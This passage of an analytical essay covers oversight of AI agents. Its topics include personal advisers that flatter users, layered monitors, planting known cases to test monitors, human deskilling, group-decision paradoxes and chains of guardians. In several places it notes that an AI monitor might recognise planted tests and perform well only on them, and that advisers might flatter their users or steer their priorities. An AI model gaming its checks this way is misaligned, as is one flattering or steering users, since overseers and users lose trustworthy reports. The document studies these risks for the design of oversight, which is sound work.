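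The adviser may not be free to help. Kulveit imagines an adviser that agrees its user is losing influence and recommends sweeping reform of the government. It then explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems oversee it, and offers mental health advice instead.

Advice also can't create bargaining power. Greenblatt's 2025 proposals aim to help people use the power they currently have, and one critic asked what that means for a worker who owns almost nothing and whom robots outperform. Another pointed out that AI representatives would probably be unequal, with one modest system for each citizen and thousands of stronger ones for the government. The notes largely accept the danger of inequality. They treat extreme concentration of power as a serious risk and give a rough guess that it is about ten times as likely as a future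 in which AI is well aligned but everyone loses power.

### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a loyal adviser would supply the foresight its user lacks. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which AI that satisfies people's preferences won't produce wisdom that wasn't already there. He could still see the appeal of the optimistic view that people will ask AI how to avoid disasters, because they don't want them, and that the AI will answer.

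The two thoughts conflict because a person can want incompatible things. A man may want to keep his savings safe but not want to hear that his religious community's investment fund is failing. An adviser that respects the second wish lets him lose the money. Christiano would probably call it misaligned, since its user ends up miserable. Byrnes replies that no adviser could have satisfied both wishes, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the AI ignored its user's preferences. The adviser can also influence which wish the man puts first by choosing which consequences to emphasise.

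Developers could train advisers to give more weight to the preferences that people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes thinks this might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would decide which of their users' wishes count. The adviser would also be changing its users on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users control the adviser. And people who are not yet wise would still choose which advisers to build and buy.

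The market may favour agreeable advisers over truthful ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the case against its own position, in which companies gradually stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude favourably, which offers some support for this scenario. The notes answer that AI must be truthful wherever users can check it, that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and that the companies' own staff would want honest answers.

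One commenter argued that knowing about a danger does not guarantee action, since countries have done too little about climate change despite detailed warnings from scientists. Another thought this was too gloomy and read the latest scientific reports as less alarming about the current course.

Even if most people ignored their advisers, those who listened might keep some influence. One participant calculated that if only 1% of people listened, human control over the future could fall a hundredfold, but this would be a one-time drop that left some control in place. The listeners could then help others. This is somewhat reassuring if the aim is to prevent the complete loss of human control, but much less so if the aim is collective control, because the other 99% would have lost their say.

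## Whether monitors reproduce the problem they are meant to solve

If personal advisers give people warnings they cannot act on alone, somebody has to monitor the aggregate effects and have the power to intervene. People then depend on whoever does the monitoring. The six cases differ a good deal in how they arrange this monitoring and the power to intervene.

| Case | What the monitor watches | Principal | Response | Who sets the thresholds | Evidence |
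|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges | Share prices and indexes | Exchanges, under a public regulator | Pause | Exchanges propose, the regulator approves | Decades of use, including several crises |
| Central-bank AI | Market indicators and firms' answers | Central bank | Corrective action | Central bank, in advance | A theoretical model |
| Agent markets | Transactions and links between agents | Market operator | Alert, pause and corrective action | Operator, partly in secret | Simulations with small groups of agents |
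| OpenAI's agent tests | Runs, accounts and networks | OpenAI | Alert, with automatic pauses planned | OpenAI | One serious incident, partly reviewed by outsiders |
| Chatbot conversations | Ratings and summaries of conversations | Anthropic | Alert | Anthropic, which has set no level that requires action | Large samples, with a small human check |
| Personal advisers | Consequences for one user | That user | Alert | Each user | Arguments, and games between language models |

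Only the stock exchanges combine an indicator that everyone accepts, public thresholds, authority over all participants and a long record. Their halts use no AI. Personal advisers are the only monitors here that work directly for the people affected, but they have no authority over anyone else. The other five work for an institution, so the people affected control the monitor only as far as they control the institution.

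### The objection and its missing step

The case against monitoring as a remedy has four premises:

1. Each principal may control its own AI while the principals together fail to control the combined result.
2. A monitor is itself a delegate, because it acts for others with some discretion.
3. If every principal has its own monitor, somebody must coordinate the monitors.
4. If one monitor serves everyone, the principals must agree on its purpose, and a single party may capture it.

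Monitoring moves the aggregation problem up a level without solving it. In the grid example, ten thousand households could each buy a monitor that warns of an overload, and each would still gain by charging its car at the cheap hour. If they instead shared one monitor that delayed some of the cars, they would argue about whose car has to wait, and a household whose members work nights would want different rules from its neighbours.

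The claim that individual control doesn't add up to collective control is now well supported. How far a monitor is a delegate depends on how much discretion it has. A circuit breaker that compares a price with a fixed number has almost none, because the people who chose the number made the judgement beforehand. A central bank's AI that selects a remedy during a crisis has a great deal. The objection that monitors are themselves delegates is therefore strongest against those that would be most useful in an unfamiliar emergency.

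But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the problem is as hard among the monitors as it was among the agents. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs that might affect each other, while three monitors form three. If the households can replace a daily contest over the cheap hour with one argument a year about a single number, they gain some control, even though some conflict remains.

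### Fewer monitors and slower decisions

A monitor can also have a much simpler task than the systems it watches. The grid's monitor needs the total load and the cables' capacity, and can ignore what each household wants. A simple task is easier for outsiders to check, as when a trading halt follows a published rule.

The strongest reply to the objection is that people choose thresholds before the emergency, so they can deliberate for months about a response that takes a second. The SEC took 70 days to approve price bands for overnight trading, which would be far too slow during a crash but did no harm beforehand.

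Even a small number of monitors can interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, trading halts that made sense for individual shares helped disrupt the funds that owned those shares. Public authorities have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that AI agents make it less clear which of them is responsible and may delay intervention.

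A slow public procedure also gives interested companies time to influence it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that industry's role in writing the standards under the Act could weaken the limits on agents. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* notes that the AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Companies can influence the rules in these ways without conspiring. The public does not always use its chance to object, and the SEC received no comments on the overnight bands.

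### A billion events a day

Because monitors can have simple tasks, people can also arrange them in layers. If agents produce a billion events a day, a first layer of AI that passes on one event in 1,000 leaves a million. A second layer with the same rate leaves 1,000 for people to review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 83 hours, which eleven people could finish in a working day.

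If 100 of the billion events are harmful and each of the two layers catches 95% of the harmful events that reach it, about 90 reach the eleven people (100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25), which is a very good result for such a small group. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Filtering reduces the volume people must review, but it leaves most of the judgements to software.

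Both figures, 1,000 events and 90 harmful ones, assume that the layers make their mistakes independently. If both layers miss exactly the same harmful events, 95 reach people instead of 90, because the second layer passes on every one that the first caught. False alarms are the bigger worry, because a second layer similar to the first will probably flag the same harmless events. If it passes on one in ten of them, people receive about 100,000 events a day and can read only one in a hundred.

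Independence is more valuable in an arrangement like DeepMind's four layers, where a harmful event escapes only if every layer misses it.

An average detection rate of 95% can also hide a blind spot. If there are 20 equally common kinds of harmful event, a monitoring layer could reach that average by catching 95% of each kind, or by catching every event of 19 familiar kinds and none of the twentieth. In the second case, the people relying on the monitor would get no warning of an emergency of the twentieth kind.

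Reading a random sample of the rejected events would hardly ever reveal this. The first layer rejects about 999 million events a day, and in this example 5 of them are harmful. Someone who read 10,000 rejected events would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a harmful one.

Planting known cases works far better. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains why with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to compare the cash in the till with the day's bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

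The same method would work on the two layers of AI. An overseer who planted 200 harmful events a day would expect the monitor to flag about 180, and could see at once if the number fell to 120, without examining the other billion events. This is good evidence against the idea that watching a monitor must be as hard as watching the agents.

Rahman acknowledges that the method is open to collusion, because the monitor can skip the work if somebody reveals which cases are tests. An AI monitor that could distinguish planted events from real ones might likewise perform well only on the tests. The method also tests only for failures that somebody expected, as with the errors planted in the editor's drafts.

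### When people can no longer judge the thresholds

Setting thresholds in advance has the same limitation. Agents might get around a limit on transactions per minute by bundling a hundred deals into each transaction. The market's operator can fix the rule in an afternoon, but only after someone understands the market well enough to see that the transaction count no longer measures how much trading is happening.

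The World Economic Forum article argues that AI erodes this kind of understanding by taking over the practice that maintains it, the same irony of automation that Bainbridge described. In the article's example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any may lose the intuition for noticing when someone has deliberately left out a clause.

The best-known field evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the doctors had worked with AI, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

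*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises why other researchers dispute that this shows a loss of skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study covered only nineteen doctors. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors keep learning while they use AI. A decline in doctors' skill is therefore plausible but far from established, and nobody has measured one among people who set thresholds.

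The evidence is firmer that people overestimate how well they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A committee could review a monitor's record just as diligently and never ask for the figure that shows the monitor is failing. The study shows that activity and confidence are poor signs of good oversight, but not that these people had once been better at the job.

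*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an organisation might lose its human skill at detecting errors even if its managers see the loss coming. Human skill adds less when an automatic checker is already very good, so practice becomes less worthwhile. In the paper's illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops routine practice altogether, and its staff detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails.

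These percentages come from invented settings, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone being careless. The organisation in the model does well on average because failures are rare. Retraining narrows the gap between the two organisations to 6 percentage points within ten periods, which would be soon enough for a slow harm but too late in a market crash.

An organisation that intends to retrain staff after a failure therefore needs them to have more skill than required beforehand. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. To remain at the required level of 1 until the training helps, they have to start at 1.372, since 1.372 × 0.9³ is 1. People should probably also become quicker to pause when a monitor fails. In the model, if staff accept false alarms in 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%, their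 detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill.

The law requires regular practice in some jobs. An American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Central banks and exchanges could hold regular drills in which staff diagnose a simulated crisis without AI. Drills would be an imperfect substitute for real experience. Pilots land planes every week, but people who set crisis thresholds may go a decade without a crisis and can only practise on imagined ones.

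Weak oversight may also affect the next generation of monitors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers commonly train AI on human feedback, so careless oversight could reinforce itself through training. An approval looks the same in the data whether the reviewer checked or had stopped reading.

### Three principals and one pause

Agreement can be difficult even among people with excellent judgement. Suppose three principals run a monitor together. They have agreed that it should pause activity if an indicator has risen and such a rise is harmful, and otherwise not. They vote like this:

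| | Has the indicator risen? | Is such a rise harmful? | Should the monitor pause activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principal B | Yes | No | No |
| Principal C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each principal's views are consistent. B sees the rise but considers it harmless, and C considers such a rise harmful but doubts that it has happened. Yet a majority accepts each reason for a pause, and a majority rejects the pause. An AI system told to carry out the will of the majority would have contradictory instructions.

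The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that better voting rules cannot remove this difficulty entirely. They considered procedures that turn members' opinions on connected questions into opinions of the group. They required a procedure to accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, and decide the group's answer to each question only from the members' answers to that question, using the same rule for every question. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions that includes everything that follows from them.

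The theorem shows that a contradiction can occur, but not how often. For instance, if the three principals had agreed on whether the indicator had risen, a majority vote would not have produced a contradiction. Groups can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the theorem's conditions, and List and Pettit examine several ways to do this.

One option is for the principals to vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. The monitor would then pause, although two of the three principals oppose pausing. A threshold set in advance works much like this, because the principals decide what counts as a harmful rise and the pause follows from the measurement. This is sensible when an instrument supplies the measurement. If the principals also vote on whether the indicator has risen, B can prevent the pause by falsely denying that it has.

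They could instead give one person or body the final decision. That guarantees consistency, but whoever captures that body controls the result. Discussion may also bring the members' opinions close enough together for majority voting to work. Discussion takes time, which is another reason to hold it before the emergency.

The last option is to require more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, requiring support from more than two-thirds of the members prevents contradictions. In a group of three that means unanimity, and the group in the example would decide none of the questions. List and Pettit warn that groups that act only on broad agreement often can't act at all.

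A monitor therefore needs a rule for what happens when its principals disagree, and the rule will favour somebody. In US markets, a halt in trading during the day ends after a fixed time, so trading resumes unless somebody intervenes. If a pause lasted until everyone agreed to end it, a single principal could keep the others' agents idle and demand concessions. Agreeing on a rule is hard, but the principals need to do it only once and can do it before they know whom it will favour in a particular crisis.

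### Who guards the guardians

Somebody must also make sure that the monitor follows the rules the principals choose. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guardians, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guardian needs another to watch it, no finite number of guardians is enough. Hurwicz replied that many rules work tolerably well in practice, and he described several ways the chain of guardians can end.

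Some devices need no guardian, such as the car-park spikes Hurwicz mentions, which slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some honest people, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", have the power to correct those below them. Self-interest can also lead officials to stop corruption. In one of his examples, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials organised a sting that helped their own careers. Voters can act as the final guardians by removing elected supervisors who tolerate corruption.

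Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this succeeds if being watched makes a guard behave truthfully, which is a demanding condition. If guard 1 steals from the treasure, guard 2 should report the theft, and if guard 2 keeps quiet, guard 3 should report guard 2. If guard 3 also keeps quiet, only guard 1, who stole the treasure, is left to report guard 3.

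The circle therefore depends on guards 2 and 3 not failing together. If each has an independent 80% chance of being honest, the theft goes unreported 4% of the time. If one employer has bribed either both or neither, that rises to 20%.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers the circle vulnerable for this reason and studies a chain in which a new monitor checks each accusation. His monitors have no ethical motives, sometimes miss wrongdoing, and can take a bribe from the person they are investigating. A culprit who faces a $10 million fine would pay up to $10 million for the monitor's silence, so the reward for reporting must be at least that large. But that reward also tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. If a second monitor exposes half of all false accusations, the fine for making one must be at least $20 million to deter them.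 The second monitor's reward must then be at least $20 million, the third's at least $40 million, and the eleventh's more than $10 billion.

Any real budget for rewards and punishments runs out somewhere in such a chain of monitors. The last monitor then has no reason to investigate honestly, so the one before it can be dishonest without being punished, and the same applies to every monitor back to the first. Strulovici therefore answers "no one" to Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards, provided that rewards and punishments are limited.

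The proof is a strong argument against relying on money alone, but a weaker one against Hurwicz's other solutions, because an honest person anywhere in the chain breaks its assumptions. Strulovici concludes that institutions need ethical people. He adds that having several monitors at each level might make bribery harder, but they would have to reach a joint decision about their findings. That brings back the voting problem, although three monitors who report whether a log is complete answer only one question, so they can't contradict themselves the way the three principals did.

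A company can't bribe a simple program, but it can tamper with one or bribe the people who maintain it. Whether a more capable AI monitor could serve as one of Hurwicz's intervenors depends on whether the monitor is itself aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that no finite number of AI supervisors, each checking the next, can provide a certified guarantee that the system at the bottom will keep behaving properly. Even if the proof is right, it concerns certainty about very general systems. Engineers can verify a program that compares a price with a number, and exchanges have found trading halts useful without a guarantee that they will always work.

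Mutual checking can end the regress only if the checkers can see each other's failures, gain more from reporting them than from hiding them, and are independent enough that no single party can capture them all. At least one of them should also answer to the people affected. A regulator that reads the exchanges' records, under a legislature that voters can replace, comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Adding layers of AI does not bring a company close to meeting them if it runs the agents, the monitor and the investigation itself.

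### Pausing, correcting and permanent slowing

How tightly a monitor should be controlled depends on what it can do. A mistaken pause mostly causes delay, but a mistaken loan or expulsion may be impossible to reverse. Firms also have more reason to capture a monitor that can take corrective action than one that can only pause activity. Few firms would pay much to control a monitor that can only stop a market for ten minutes, apart from those that profit from the interruption. If the monitor can lend $10 billion, every weak bank has a reason to influence its rules.

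However, principals who disagree as A, B and C did may waste the time a pause gives them. In a bank run, a pause means closing the doors, which confirms depositors' fears, so a corrective action agreed in advance may be the only response that works. In other cases, a pause is the safer power to give a monitor whose judgement nobody has tested.

The principals could also slow the system permanently. In the fast example from the beginning, harm doubles every minute and becomes irreversible after six doublings, while people without a monitor need 80 minutes to respond. If the agents could trade only once every 15 minutes, and harm could at most double in each round, people would have 90 minutes and could stop the harm without a monitor. With ten-minute rounds, they would have an hour and would need an alert to respond in time.

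Like the spikes in Hurwicz's car park, a fixed limit on speed has no discretion, so it is hardly a delegate. It also doesn't depend on choosing the right indicator, so it gives people time even in an emergency that nobody foresaw. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) makes a related argument about the parts of a single AI system, comparing constant correction to a city that needs a policeman for every transaction. Chai prefers structures that make bad conduct disadvantageous from the start, but maintains that people must still choose the structure, set its rules and watch the results.

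The drawback of permanent slowing is that everyone pays for it on ordinary days too. If a market produces $1 million of benefit an hour around the clock and slower trading loses 2% of it, the cost is about $175 million a year. Ten three-hour pauses a year would cost $30 million. Slowing would be worth the extra $145 million only if it prevented at least that much harm a year that the pauses would miss. That is quite possible in a market where one failure could be catastrophic, but unlikely in a market for restaurant bookings.

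Competition is an obstacle to speed limits too, because agents would leave for faster markets. A speed limit therefore needs the same joint agreement as a shared monitor, and somebody has to catch those who evade it. Checking the time between trades is at least much easier than judging whether a group of agents is dangerous. Slowing agents down would also do little to stop people losing their judgement to chatbots, because that loss is already gradual.
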